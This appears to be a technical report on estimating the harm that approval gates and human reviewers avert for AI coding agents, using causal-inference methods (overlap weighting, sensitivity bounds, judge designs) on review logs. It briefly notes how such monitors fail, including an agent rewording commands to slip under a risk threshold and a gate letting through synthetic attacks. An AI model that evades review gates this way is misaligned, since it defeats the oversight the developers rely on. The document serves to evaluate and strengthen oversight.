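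Li used this result to build a cautious upgrade. It follows the new rule unless the two rules disagree and the log lacks outcomes for one of their choices, in which case it keeps the old rule's choice. In all five runs on public tool-choice problems with some outcomes hidden, the log was enough to identify the difference in performance between this upgrade and the old rule, although not the performance of either. Sampling error was still a problem, and Li's conservative intervals did not confirm that a new rule was better in any of the 15 runs on the public problems.

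### Restricting the estimate to borderline proposals

Analysts often respond to poor overlap by changing the population they study. Trimming, which Kireyev used on the chat logs, drops cases with extreme probabilities. Only the low ones matter when estimating harm averted. In the version of the worked example where the reviewer approves 1% of risky proposals, review averts 400 harms, 396 of them from risky proposals. Dropping proposals with an approval probability below 10% would remove all the risky ones and leave an estimate of 4 harms averted.

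The trimmed population can also be hard to describe. Bonvini, McClean and colleagues (2021), in *Incremental causal effects*, note that when analysts trim by estimated probabilities, the quantity they estimate depends on the sample. Two teams with different models of the same reviewer would report on different sets of proposals.

Overlap weighting replaces the cut-off with weights that change gradually. It weights each case by the probability of the decision the case did not receive, so an approved action gets weight 1 − e(X) and a blocked proposal gets e(X). Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *What is Overlap Weighting, How Has it Evolved* that this concentrates the analysis on patients who could plausibly have received either treatment. No weight can exceed 1, and the method has the smallest variance in large samples within a broad family of weighting methods.

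In the worked example, an approved routine action gets a weight of 0.05 and an approved risky one 0.60. With the harm after a block set to zero, the estimated effect of execution is

(76 × 0.05 + 160 × 0.60) / (7,600 × 0.05 + 800 × 0.60) = 11.6%.

The 11.6% result is the harm rate in an artificial population in which 56% of proposals are risky. It lies between the 4.8% rate for all proposals and the 15.25% rate for blocked ones, so multiplying it by the 1,600 blocks gives 186 harms averted instead of 244. The 100 hard-denied attempts have zero weight, so the result would be 11.6% whether they were harmless or disastrous.

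Lu and colleagues argue that a comparison is most informative for patients whose best treatment is uncertain. For the same reason, a developer could use overlap weights to estimate how dangerous the borderline proposals are. Overlap weights are a poor way to measure a gate's overall effect, because a good gate blocks the most dangerous proposals most reliably, and those proposals get the least weight.

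### Shifting the odds of approval

Another way to avoid the missing outcomes is to ask about a smaller change. Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, proposes multiplying everyone's odds of treatment by a constant δ. The odds of approval are e(X)/(1 − e(X)), so the new approval probability is

q(X) = δ·e(X) / [δ·e(X) + 1 − e(X)].

When e(X) is 0 or 1, q(X) has the same value, so the method doesn't need to assume overlap. It still assumes consistency and unconfoundedness.

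Doubling the odds of approval in the worked example raises the approval rate from 40% to 57.1% for risky proposals and from 95% to 97.4% for routine ones. The expected harm is then about 229 from risky actions (2,000 × 0.571 × 0.20) and about 78 from routine ones. The total is about 307, compared with 236 under the present rule.

Weighting gives the same answer. If the harm after a block is zero, each approved action counts δ/[δ·e(X) + 1 − e(X)] times. When δ is 2, this weight is 1.43 for risky actions and 1.03 for routine ones, and it cannot exceed 2, whereas the weight 1/e(X) has no upper limit. If the reviewer approves only 1% of risky proposals, the estimate for doubled odds is about 86 harms with a standard error of 4.4. The estimate for executing everything had a standard error of 199. The doubled-odds estimate is more precise because it concerns a much smaller change, since doubling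 the odds of approval raises a 1% chance only to 1.98%.

An accurate outcome model protects less against errors in the approval probabilities, e(X), than it would in an ordinary doubly robust estimate, because the analyst needs e(X) to define the new rule as well as to calculate weights. Bonvini and colleagues show that the bias of their recommended estimator includes the squared error in e(X). An analyst who knew the correct harm rates but used an approval probability of 0.84 for every proposal would estimate about 339 harms instead of 307.

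Kennedy describes these effects as more descriptive than prescriptive. They show how outcomes would vary if reviewers kept their present pattern of approvals but became slightly more lenient. Plotting the outcomes for many values of δ gives a curve that is easy to read. But a manager cannot instruct people to double their odds of approval, although a gate that approves at random could follow that instruction exactly. Changing δ has no effect on a gate with a fixed threshold, because its approval probabilities are all 0 or 1. Overlap weighting also fails for this gate, because no kind of proposal has both approvals and blocks.

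### Bounds from smoothness

To evaluate a looser threshold, an analyst has to assume something about the proposals above the old one. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, replace a single prediction with a limit on how fast the expected outcome can change. If two cases are a distance d apart, their expected outcomes may differ by at most L·d, where the analyst chooses L. The calculation is then short:

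1. Fit an outcome model on the approved actions.
2. For each blocked proposal that the new rule would approve, take the predicted harm of every approved action and add L times the distance between the two. The smallest result is the upper limit.
3. Subtract L times the distance instead. The largest result is the lower limit.
4. Add up the limits, keeping each harm rate between 0 and 1, and combine them with the ordinary estimate for the kinds of proposal that do have outcomes.

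In the risk-score example, approved commands at score 3 do harm 4% of the time. If one point on the score can change the harm rate by at most 4 percentage points, the rate at score 4 is between 0% and 8%, so approving the 1,000 commands at score 4 would add between 0 and 80 harms. The true number is 80, the top of that range.

The log can rule out values of L that are too small but cannot show that a value is large enough. The harm rate rises by 2 percentage points between scores 2 and 3, so L must be at least 0.02. An analyst who set L to 0.02 would predict between 20 and 60 extra harms, a range that excludes the true number. Khan and colleagues warn that outcomes may change faster where nobody has observed them. They suggest starting from the decision instead. If a developer would accept at most 100 extra harms, the looser gate is acceptable as long as L is no more than 0.06. The developer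 then has to judge whether a one-point increase in the score could plausibly raise the harm rate by more than 6 percentage points.

Sometimes assuming that the scores rank commands correctly by danger is enough to decide whether to keep the gate. If commands at score 4 are at least as dangerous as those at score 3, approving them would add at least 40 harms. The assumption gives no useful upper limit, but that minimum may justify keeping the gate as it is.

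Khan and colleagues tested their bounds on an hour of records from Yahoo's front page, where the site had shown articles at random. They simulated a rule that showed any article to users above a threshold of 0.5 on one characteristic and only the more promising articles to everyone else. Logs from this rule covered every choice that a higher threshold would allow, but a lower threshold would show some users articles that the simulated rule had never shown them. For lower thresholds, a model's predictions overestimated the click rate. With L set to 1, the bounds were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than bounds that assumed only that a click rate lies between 0 and 1.

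*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) uses a similar approach to choose a new rule from data produced by a fixed rule, and applies it to pre-trial risk assessment. The method picks the rule with the smallest worst-case regret and limits the probability of doing worse than the existing rule. Its drawback is that it is cautious. In one comparison by Khan and colleagues, its intervals were 40–50% wider than those from their own method.

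Smoothness is easier to defend for a numerical score than for the text of a command. Anthropic observes that the same push of code can be routine or an exfiltration depending on where it lands. Two commands that differ only in the repository address are close by most measures of text similarity, but one may be harmless and the other a serious leak. A distance that ignores the destination would therefore give bounds that are narrow and wrong. Including many more details makes the bounds too wide to use, because most proposals are far from each other in a space with many dimensions.

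### Treating consistent blocks as labels

When experienced reviewers always block a certain kind of action, their agreement might be evidence that the action is dangerous. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose using this agreement as training data. They first model the experts' decisions to estimate the chance of seeing each case's outcome. Where that chance is below a small limit, such as 5%, they record the experts' implied prediction as the outcome. They then train a model on these cases and the observed ones, and can use weighting to correct for the remaining selection.

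They tested this on data from a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using only the first referral for each child. Call workers decide which referrals to investigate, and the data include later removals from home only for investigated referrals. Adding the experts' labels hardly changed overall accuracy, probably because only a few referrals had highly predictable rejections. In a partly simulated version with many confident rejections, a model trained only on observed outcomes generalised badly to the rejected cases, and adding the labels corrected this. But the simulation made every confident rejection correct, so it could not test whether experts are right when they agree.

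In a review log, these labels would greatly exaggerate the harm averted. Reviewers block an action when the risk is too high, even if they don't expect it to do harm. The gate in the risk-score example blocks all 1,000 commands at score 5, and this method would label all of them harmful when only 160 are. The evaluation would also be circular, because a reviewer who always blocked more kinds of action would be credited with averting more harm. The labels are better suited to training a new gate to agree with confident reviewers.

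Reviewers can also share a mistake. If they have all learned to distrust a certain command-line option, they will block harmless uses of it as consistently as dangerous ones. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* that consistency may come from shared errors or biases, and that the data alone cannot rule this out. Their method addresses a narrower problem. When only one expert has judged each case, it estimates how much each expert's past decisions influenced a prediction, to distinguish agreement among many experts from the habits of one or two.

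Agreement between reviewers is even weaker evidence when the review is automated. If a single gate decides every case, there are no other reviewers' decisions to compare with its own, and several gates built on the same language model are likely to share that model's errors.

### Comparing proposals on either side of a threshold

A fixed threshold allows one useful comparison, between proposals that score just below it and those that score just above it. If the threshold is 0.7, proposals that score 0.69 and 0.71 may be almost equally dangerous, but the gate approves the first and blocks the second. Social scientists call this kind of comparison a regression discontinuity design.

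Comparing proposals that scored just below and just above the threshold of 0.7 works well for outcomes that the log records on both sides. If agents complete 82% of tasks in which a proposal scored just below the threshold and 74% of those in which one scored just above it, a block at the threshold lowers task success by about 8 percentage points. This assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at the threshold. An agent that rewords its commands until they score below it would violate that assumption.

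The logs show harm from execution only for actions that scored below the threshold. If 6% of the actions just below it did harm, the analyst can assume that a similar share of those just above it would have done harm, because danger should not jump between scores of 0.69 and 0.71. This gives a rough estimate of the effect of raising the threshold slightly, but no information about proposals that score 0.95.

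*Counterfactual Learning with General Data-Generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2023) turns this comparison into a general method for evaluating new rules with logs from fixed ones. For each case, the method calculates how often the old rule would choose each action if the inputs were slightly different. Near a boundary, slightly different inputs lead to different actions, so the method uses the cases there to estimate how outcomes differ between actions. It then applies that difference to all cases.

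In a simulation with a fixed logging rule, the method's typical error was about 0.06, compared with 0.34 for a regression model. The simulation's conditions suited the method, because the difference between actions was the same for everyone, as the method assumes, and the regression had the wrong shape. The researchers also studied Mercari, an online marketplace that offered coupons to customers whose predicted benefit was above a cut-off. Customers selected by the rule spent slightly less on average than the others, but near the cut-off, selection was estimated to increase spending by between 35% and 92% of the average. The comparison was possible because Mercari could see what customers spent whether or not they received a coupon.

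Assuming a constant difference is especially hard to justify for a risk score, because the score is meant to identify proposals that would do more harm. In the five-score example, applying the 4% harm rate at the boundary to all 2,000 blocked commands gives an estimate of 80 harms, but those commands would have caused 240. The harm rates among approved commands, 1%, 2% and 4%, already contradict the assumption. Narita and colleagues note that without this assumption, their estimate for a fixed rule applies only to cases at the boundary, which may be enough to evaluate a small change in the threshold.

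Other methods use randomness from outside the rule. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) addresses systems that always show the same ranked list to the same kind of user, and it relies on the natural variation in what users click. For a hard-deny rule, the nearest equivalent is users running blocked commands by hand, but they are unlikely to choose those commands at random.

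## When reviewers know something the log does not

Human reviewers usually approve some proposals of each kind, so their logs don't have the gaps that a fixed gate leaves. But reviewers may also act on information that nobody logged, which can break unconfoundedness without leaving any sign in the log. An analyst can still calculate how wrong the estimate could be by assuming a limit on how much the reviewers' private knowledge mattered.

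### One log, several truths

In the earlier variant with test and live systems, review prevented 444 harms, but the estimate from the log was 244. The gap could be larger with the same log. Suppose the 2,000 risky proposals fall into two equal groups that reviewers can tell apart fairly well but the log does not distinguish.

| Hidden half | Proposals | Approved | Harms after approval | Blocked | Harms if the blocked actions had run |
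|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% harmful, 64% approved | 1,000 | 640 | 64 | 360 | 36 |
| 60% harmful, 16% approved | 1,000 | 160 | 96 | 840 | 504 |
| All risky | 2,000 | 800 | 160 | 1,200 | 540 |

The log still contains 800 approved risky actions, 160 of which caused harm. But executing every proposal, including the routine ones, would cause 780 harms instead of 480, so review averted 544 instead of 244. Weighting, outcome prediction and the doubly robust estimator would all still give 244.

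The standard estimate is too low because reviewers used their private knowledge to decide which risky actions to block. The safer half of the risky actions makes up 80% of those approved but only 30% of those blocked. The harm rate among approved risky actions, 20%, therefore understates the 45% rate among blocked ones. This gap would be wider if reviewers used their private knowledge even better, so the standard estimate most understates the effect of oversight when reviewers are most skilled.

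The error is in the opposite direction when reviewers approve the more dangerous half more often. If they approve 60% of a half that does harm 25% of the time, and 20% of a half that does harm 5% of the time, the log again shows 800 approvals and 160 harms. But the blocked risky proposals would have caused only 140 harms, and review averted 144. This could happen if the dangerous proposals came with persuasive explanations, or if harmless ones contained an option that looks alarming. Sensible reviewers can also produce this pattern. If they know that a repair to a live system is urgent, they may accept a risk they would refuse in a routine clean-up. If the log doesn't record the urgency, the approved actions will look more dangerous than the blocked ones were.

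### Bounds without any assumption about reviewers

The economist Charles Manski developed a way to calculate what such data can establish if the analyst assumes nothing about how reviewers decided. The average harm from executing everything has two parts:

E[Y(1)] = P(A = 1)·E[Y | A = 1] + P(A = 0)·E[Y(1) | A = 0].

The log contains everything except the last term, the harm rate among blocked proposals. If harm is binary, that rate must be between 0 and 1. In the worked example, the approved actions contribute 236 harms and the 1,600 blocked proposals contribute between 0 and 1,600, so the total lies between 236 and 1,836, and the harm averted lies between 0 and 1,600.

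These are called worst-case bounds. The totals in the three versions of the example, 380, 480 and 780, all fall between them, and nothing in the log makes one more likely than another. A longer log would not bring the bounds closer together, because the gap between them is the share of proposals that reviewers blocked. Dividing the log by kind of proposal would not help either, since the blocked proposals of each kind could still be all harmless or all harmful. For harm measured in money, the upper bound exists only if there is a limit on how much one action can cost.

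When a reviewer approves most actions, the bounds on total harm are narrow. In OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewer denied seven of 720 reviewed actions, so the log shows to within seven how many harms would result from executing all 720.

### Comparisons that hold whatever the missing outcomes are

Even wide bounds can be enough to choose between two rules. Suppose reviewers approved 900 of 1,000 proposals of one kind, and 600 of those did harm. A rule makes an error when it approves a harmful proposal or blocks a harmless one. Approving all 1,000 would therefore produce at least 600 errors. Blocking them all would produce 300 errors on the approved proposals that did no harm, and at most 100 more on the proposals without outcomes, so it is more accurate whatever the missing outcomes would have been.

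Liu and colleagues extend this reasoning to choices that also involve fairness between two groups, such as two groups of loan applicants. They study the fairness-accuracy frontier, the set of algorithms for which no alternative is at least as accurate for both groups, at least as fair, and strictly better on one of these measures. The missing outcomes affect both the algorithm being evaluated and the alternatives, so a valid comparison has to use the same values for those outcomes for every algorithm.

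For unrestricted selection, they measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by how similar the two groups' approval rates are. The fairness measure depends only on decisions, so the missing outcomes don't affect it. They give a criterion for whether any possible set of missing outcomes would put an existing algorithm that makes yes-or-no decisions on the frontier. If none would, they construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. A regulator could therefore conclude that a better algorithm exists without knowing how accurate either one is.

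Other measures of accuracy and fairness require unconfoundedness and strict overlap. For these, Liu and colleagues estimate the frontier with an inverse-probability correction and provide a statistical test for whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. Their empirical applications are still in development, so they do not yet report how often real data allow the stronger conclusion.

### Limiting how far hidden knowledge changes approval

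For most questions about harm averted, the worst-case bounds are too wide to be useful. An analyst can narrow them by assuming that reviewers' private knowledge had some influence, but a limited one. The marginal sensitivity model, which dates from a 2006 paper by Tan, puts the limit on the odds of approval. With a factor Λ chosen by the analyst, it requires

1/Λ ≤ (odds of approval given X and the hidden information) / (odds of approval given X) ≤ Λ.

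If Λ is 1, the hidden information made no difference, which is unconfoundedness. In the split example, the overall odds of approval for risky proposals are 0.40/0.60, or 0.67. The odds are 1.78 for the safer half, which is 2.67 times the overall odds, and 0.19 for the dangerous half, which is lower than the overall odds by a factor of 3.5. Λ must therefore be at least 3.5 for the model to include this split.

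The effect on the estimate is easiest to follow through the weights:

1. Under unconfoundedness, each approved risky action represents itself and 1.5 blocked ones.
2. A factor of 3.5 lets the 1.5 vary from action to action, between 0.43 and 5.25.
3. The approved risky actions must still represent 1,200 blocked proposals in total.
4. For the highest estimate, each of the 160 harmful actions represents 5.25 blocked ones, which gives 840 harms. The 640 harmless actions share the other 360 blocked proposals.
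5. For the lowest estimate, each harmful action represents only 0.43 blocked ones, which gives 69 harms.

Doing the same for routine proposals gives between 70 and 854 harms averted. The true number in the split, 544, is well inside this range. The upper limit is higher than the true number because it is calculated as if every harmful approved action were of a type that reviewers nearly always blocked. In the split, 64 of the 160 harms came from the half that reviewers usually approved.

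### Limiting how much more harmful the blocked actions are

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, put the limit on outcomes instead. Their general method bounds the difference in harm rate between blocked and approved cases with the same X. Unconfoundedness sets that difference to zero, and the worst-case bounds allow it to be anything possible. One version between these extremes uses a factor Γ, so that the harm rate of blocked proposals is at most

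Γ·m(X),

and never above 100%. A second factor can set a minimum in the same way.

In the split, 45% of blocked risky proposals would have done harm, compared with 20% of approved ones, so Γ must be 2.25 for risky proposals. For routine proposals, the two rates are the same and a factor of 1 is enough. Multiplying every harm rate among blocked proposals by Γ also multiplies the estimate of harm averted by Γ, unless some rate reaches 100%. If blocked proposals are between 1 and 2.25 times as harmful as similar approved ones, review averted between 244 and 549 harms. The upper limit is 5 above the true number, 544, because it applies the factor of 2.25 to routine proposals too.

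If hidden knowledge changes the odds of approval by at most a factor of Λ, then the harm rate among blocked proposals is at most Λ times the rate among approved ones with the same X. With Λ = 3.5, the harm rate among blocked risky proposals could be as high as 70%, although it is 45% in the split that required that Λ.

Rambachan and colleagues prefer limits on outcomes because it is hard to reason about how much some unknown consideration influenced the past choices of judges, doctors or managers. Several people may also have shaped one decision, as in lending, where the bank decides whether to make an offer and the applicant decides whether to accept it. The same happens in a review log when a gate blocks a command and the user overrides it. People who handle incidents may find it easier to estimate how much worse the blocked commands were than how much what a reviewer remembered changed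 the odds of approval.

Either kind of limit still needs overlap, because without approved actions there is no harm rate to multiply.

### The factor that would reverse a decision

An analyst can report the smallest factor that would change the decision instead of choosing one. Suppose a developer is considering a looser policy that keeps every current approval and also allows a random third of the blocked risky proposals. Under unconfoundedness, this policy would add 80 harms, so a developer willing to accept up to 120 would adopt it. The added harms would exceed that limit if blocked risky proposals were more than 120/80 = 1.5 times as harmful as approved ones. In the split they are 2.25 times as harmful, so the policy would add 180 harms and adopting it would be the wrong choice.

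Random variation in the log reduces this margin. The estimate of 80 uses a 20% harm rate measured on 800 approved actions, so its standard error is about 5.7. At the upper end of the 95% interval, about 91, the reversal factor falls to 120/91, or about 1.3.

If reviewers are usually right about danger, their private knowledge strengthens the case for keeping human review and weakens the case for loosening it. Suppose the developer wants to keep review as long as it prevents at least 100 harms. The estimate is 244, so this decision would be wrong only if blocked proposals were less than 41% as harmful as approved ones that look the same in the log. Either reviewers' private knowledge would have to mislead them badly, or they would have to be approving proposals they knew were dangerous, for reasons such as urgency.

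Rambachan and colleagues calculate such a reversal factor for 372,346 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Only about a third led to a loan, so the bank could not observe whether the other applicants would have defaulted within five months. Assuming unconfoundedness, a credit score trained on past loans had a mean squared error of 0.169 for applicants below the median income and 0.136 for the others. The possible ranges of this error for the two groups begin to overlap when applicants without loans could be 1.69 times as likely to default as similar applicants with loans, so anyone who argues that the score may be equally accurate for both groups has to defend a factor at least that large.

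Their results also show how much a plausible factor can affect individual decisions. They built a cautious score that allowed for the possibility that applicants without loans were up to twice as likely to default. If the bank lent only to the third of applicants with the lowest predicted risk, switching to the cautious score would reverse the decision for 10.1% of all applications.

### Justifying a factor

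A reversal factor of 1.5 or 1.69 is informative only if someone can judge whether the true factor is likely to be larger. That judgement needs evidence from outside the log or assumptions about what the log omits.

We can roughly gauge how much unlogged information might matter by hiding something the log does contain. If the worked example's log did not distinguish routine from risky proposals, approved actions would have a harm rate of 2.81% and blocked ones an estimated 15.25%, 5.4 times as high. Hidden information half as important as that distinction would reverse the loosening decision. But this comparison does not put an upper limit on the effect of hidden information. Analysts tend to log the features they expect to matter most, which suggests that the hidden ones matter less, but reviewers may have relied on one decisive fact that nobody thought to log.

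Experts can also state a range, which a formula in *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) turns into a factor. This factor limits the odds of harm, p/(1 − p), so it is on a different scale from both Λ and Γ, and a reported factor means little unless readers know what it multiplies. If approved risky actions do harm 20% of the time and experts put the rate for blocked ones between 15% and 40%, the smallest factor that covers the range is 2.67. The split would need a factor of about 3.3, so bounds based on these experts' opinion would exclude the true value.

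An organisation can measure the effect of some hidden information directly. If the log omits users' prompts only because of a default setting, the organisation can record them for a month and see how much the prompts change the odds of approval and the harm rate among approved actions. This method does not cover what reviewers know from other sources.

Proxy outcomes are another way to bound the difference between blocked and approved cases. Rambachan and colleagues consider a substitute outcome available for everyone, such as default on a credit card when the question is default on a mortgage. They assume that the proxy matches the true outcome equally often in both groups. For agents, the proxy could be a language model's judgement of each proposal. If the judge is right on 90% of approved risky actions, is equally accurate on blocked ones, and marks 40% of the blocked ones as harmful,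 the true rate of harm among the blocked ones must be between 30% and 50%, or 360 to 600 harms. But if it is right on only 80% of the blocked ones, which may be harder to judge, the range widens to between 20% and 60%.

A factor also depends on what X contains and which proposals it covers. Mansouri points out that a factor measured on broad categories can be wrong within them. Blocked shell commands could be twice as harmful as approved ones overall, but ten times as harmful among commands that touch a database. An analyst who adjusts for detailed text therefore can't use a factor measured by comparing tool names. Testing several factors and reporting only a convenient one would also be misleading. A larger factor allows every possibility that a smaller one does, so a conclusion that holds for the largest factor considered also holds for the smaller ones.

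### Why rare, severe harm is harder to bound

An average can obscure the harms that worry developers most. Mansouri studies conditional value-at-risk, a measure from finance that gives the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, or another chosen share. For a stated factor, his method gives the exact range of values that fit the data, provided that outcomes are yes-or-no, losses have a maximum and every kind of case has some chance of being observed. He applies it to the errors of predictive models, but the loss can also be whether an action does harm.

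The table does this for the worked example. The figures in its last column hold if blocked proposals are between 1 and 2.25 times as harmful as similar approved ones.

| Harm rate if everything were executed | No assumption about blocked proposals | Between 1 and 2.25 times as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 proposals | 2.4% to 18.4% | 4.8% to 7.9% |
| Worst 1,000 | 23.6% to 100% | 48.0% to 78.5% |
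| Worst 500 | 47.2% to 100% | 96.0% to 100% |

In the last column, the uncertainty is about 3 percentage points for the average but about 30 for the worst 1,000 proposals, because the same 305 uncertain harms are divided among a tenth as many cases. Sampling error grows in the same way. The range narrows again for the worst 500 because the rate cannot exceed 100%, and even the lower estimate of 480 harms nearly fills that group. A smaller tail therefore has a wider range as long as the losses stay well below their maximum, but not always otherwise.

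Severity is a further problem because the log contains so few severe cases. Suppose two of the 8,400 approved actions leaked a company's source code. Without assumptions, we can conclude only that executing every action would cause between 2 and 1,602 such leaks, and the upper limit is 801 times the lower one. For ordinary harms, the limits are 236 and 1,836, which differ by a factor of less than 8.

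A sensitivity factor could create false confidence if there were no leaks among the approved actions. Any factor multiplied by zero is zero, so the estimate for the blocked proposals would also be zero. Mansouri warns about this in his own model. But zero leaks among 800 approved risky actions are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%. Applying that rate to the 1,200 blocked risky proposals gives 4.5 leaks, and a factor of 2.25 raises this to 10. Reviewers probably block the most destructive proposals most reliably, so the true factor for severe harm could be much larger than the one for ordinary mistakes.

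### Tail risk in lending data

Mansouri tested his bounds on loans. In simulations with a factor of 2, the exact range of possible tail losses was 0.095 wide on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Allowing for sampling error widened it to 0.614 with 1,000 observations and to 0.147 with 100,000. More data removed most of the sampling error but could not narrow the range below 0.095.

He then compared three models that predict default, using 390,644 applications to the online lender LendingClub in 2012. Repayment outcomes were available for 53,367 of them. Among those loans, a logistic regression that gave extra weight to defaults had the lowest loss in the worst 5% of cases, at 0.661, and the other two models were close to 0.8. He also extended the estimate to all applicants, still assuming that applicants with the same recorded data were alike whether or not they received loans. The logistic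 regression then had the highest loss, at 0.813, and a gradient-boosting model, which combines many small decision trees, had the lowest, at 0.733.

It would keep its lead over ordinary logistic regression until the odds of default could differ by a factor of about 2.24 between similar applicants with and without loans. For the worst 10% of cases, the reversal factor was only 1.40, and the ranges were wider than for the worst 5%, where losses may already have been near their maximum, as in the worked example. All these estimates rely heavily on extrapolation, because 46% of the applicants had credit scores below the lender's minimum and no one in that group received a loan.

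Mansouri also ran a direct check on loans with known outcomes. In each of 20 trials, he hid about 55% of the outcomes in a way that made the correct factor 3. With a factor of 3, the estimated ranges contained the true tail loss in 11 to 14 trials, depending on the model and the size of the tail. Widening the ranges to allow for estimation error raised this to 19 or 20. With the tested factors below 2, the unwidened ranges never contained the true loss.

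Assuming too small a factor also led the method to rank some models in the wrong order. With a factor of 1, it ranked the models in all 120 comparisons and got 16 wrong. With the correct factor, it ranked 37 of the 60 pairs for the worst 5% of cases, all correctly, but could not rank any of the 60 pairs for the worst 10%.

Mansouri also ranks hidden outcomes by how useful they would be to recover, based on how uncertain each outcome is and how much it would change the loss, relative to the cost of finding out. In the loan experiment, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes in this order removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about the worst 5% of losses for a fixed model and cut-off, compared with 16% for a random selection. The method assumes that the outcomes already exist somewhere, as they did for these loans. A blocked command has no outcome to recover, so an organisation would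 have to run it, perhaps on a copy of the system, or find another way to learn what it would have done.

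## Comparing reviewers and review systems that approve different actions

A log cannot show what a blocked command would have done, but a different reviewer might have approved a similar one. If proposals are randomly assigned to reviewers, an analyst can compare the reviewers' results without guessing how much their private knowledge mattered.

Suppose an organisation sends each proposal at random to one of two review systems. Of every 100 proposals it receives, system A approves 90, and 4.5 harms follow, while system B approves 80, and 2.4 harms follow. If blocking a proposal causes no harm, these counts include every harm, because harms then follow only approved actions, whose outcomes the logs show. B therefore averts 2.1 more harms per 100 proposals than A.

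If B approves only proposals that A would also approve, B's 10 extra blocks must account for the whole difference, so 21% of them prevented a harm and the other 79% stopped harmless actions. We can't tell from this comparison what the 10 proposals that both systems block would have done.

### Harm per proposal and harm per approved action

Suppose a third system, C, approves only 40 proposals and also lets through 2.4 harms.

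| System | Approved per 100 proposals | Harms per 100 proposals | Harm per approved action | Extra blocks compared with A | Extra harms averted compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 4.5 | 5% | – | – |
| B | 80 | 2.4 | 3% | 10 | 2.1 |
| C | 40 | 2.4 | 6% | 50 | 2.1 |

C has the highest rate of harm per approved action, at 6%, but it allows only about half as much harm as A. Its rate is high because it blocks many harmless proposals, which leaves few harmless actions in the denominator. C is a poor system because B allows no more harm and approves twice as many actions, but C's higher rate does not make it more dangerous than A.

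A developer can also lower the rate of harm per approved action without preventing any harm. If A reviewed another 90 requests to read harmless files and approved them all, its rate would fall from 5% to 2.5%, but there would still be 4.5 harms. Two systems are therefore comparable only if they receive the same kinds of proposal, and the analyst should divide each system's harms by all the proposals it received.

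### What the comparison requires

The first requirement is that requests are assigned to reviewers at random, or nearly at random. Users of coding agents usually review their own agent's proposals, so differences between users' results may come from differences in their work. For example, a user may reject many commands because their agent has access to a live database. A shared queue, in which the next available member of a security team handles each request, allows better comparisons. Even then, the night shift may receive different requests from the day shift, so the analyst should compare reviewers within a shift.

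Bail courts in New York City have a similar arrangement, in which a rotating calendar assigns judges to court sessions. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) compared judges who worked in the same courtroom on the same shift, weekday and month. They also checked whether lenient judges received different defendants, and found mostly small differences that chance could explain.

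The reviewer must also affect harm only by approving or blocking. Economists call this the exclusion restriction, and if assignment is also random, they call the assigned reviewer an instrumental variable. A reviewer who approves a command and then watches it run, ready to interrupt, violates the restriction. If A's reviewers did this and B's did not, the 2.1 harms would still measure the difference between the two systems as a whole, but the 21% would no longer describe B's extra blocks. Arnold and colleagues call the restriction "fundamentally untestable" but consider it reasonable for bail judges, who handle only that decision in a case.

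An early block can also change what an agent proposes later, so the systems may no longer review the same proposals. Randomly assigning whole sessions to review systems and counting harm per session avoids this problem.

The 21% figure also requires that B approves no proposal that A blocks. Suppose instead that B approves five of the ten proposals that A blocks, and those five cause two harms. For the log's totals to stay the same, B must then block 15 proposals that A approves, and these must contain 4.1 harms. The harm rate among them is 27%, not 21%.

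*Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives a more extreme example, in which three judges decide whether people were negligent. The first judge finds 570 of 600 negligent people and 20 of 400 careful people liable. The third finds 330 of the negligent and 180 of the careful liable. If these were reviewers blocking harmful and harmless proposals, the first would block 80 more proposals than the third and avert 240 more harms. Dividing 240 by 80 gives an impossible harm rate of 300%. The judges differ in skill as well as strictness, so the first would not block every proposal that the third would.

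Successive versions of one gate can also fail to be nested. Anthropic changed auto mode's gate after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it with synthetic attacks. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of the ones the old version had missed, but let through about 2% of the ones the old version had caught. An engineer can check whether two gates are nested by running both on every proposal. Human reviewers' decisions cannot be rerun, but totals can sometimes prove that their approvals are not nested. If a stricter reviewer lets through more harm per proposal than a lenient one, the stricter reviewer must be approving some actions that the lenient one blocks.

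Even a sound comparison needs a lot of data. With 1,000 proposals for each system, the 95% interval for B's advantage is about 0.5 to 3.7 harms per 100 proposals. If the systems' approval rates differed by one percentage point instead of ten, the same 21% harm rate would produce a difference of 0.21 harms per 100 proposals. Detecting that difference would take about a hundred times as many proposals.

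### Contraction

Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a method called contraction to test an algorithm against judges who differ in leniency. It uses the cases of the most lenient judge, who leaves the fewest outcomes missing, and simulates a stricter decision-maker. An organisation could use it to test a new gate that would approve 80% of proposals. Suppose A reviewed 1,000 proposals and approved 900, of which 45 did harm.

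1. Take all 1,000 of A's proposals. The 100 that A blocked have no outcomes, and they stay blocked.
2. Rank the 900 approved actions by the new gate's risk score.
3. Treat the 100 with the highest scores as blocked too, which leaves 800.
4. Count the harms among those 800 and divide by 1,000.

If the 100 removed actions caused 27 of the harms, 18 harms remain, or 1.8 per 100 proposals. That is lower than B's 2.4 at the same approval rate, so the new gate appears to be better than B at selecting which actions to block.

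The calculation is correct for a system that runs a proposal only if both A and the new gate approve it, however much private knowledge A's reviewers used. It applies to the new gate alone only if the gate blocks everything that A blocked. An engineer can test this by running the gate on A's 100 blocked proposals. If the gate would approve 30 of them, the estimate describes A and the gate together, and the harm from those 30 is unknown.

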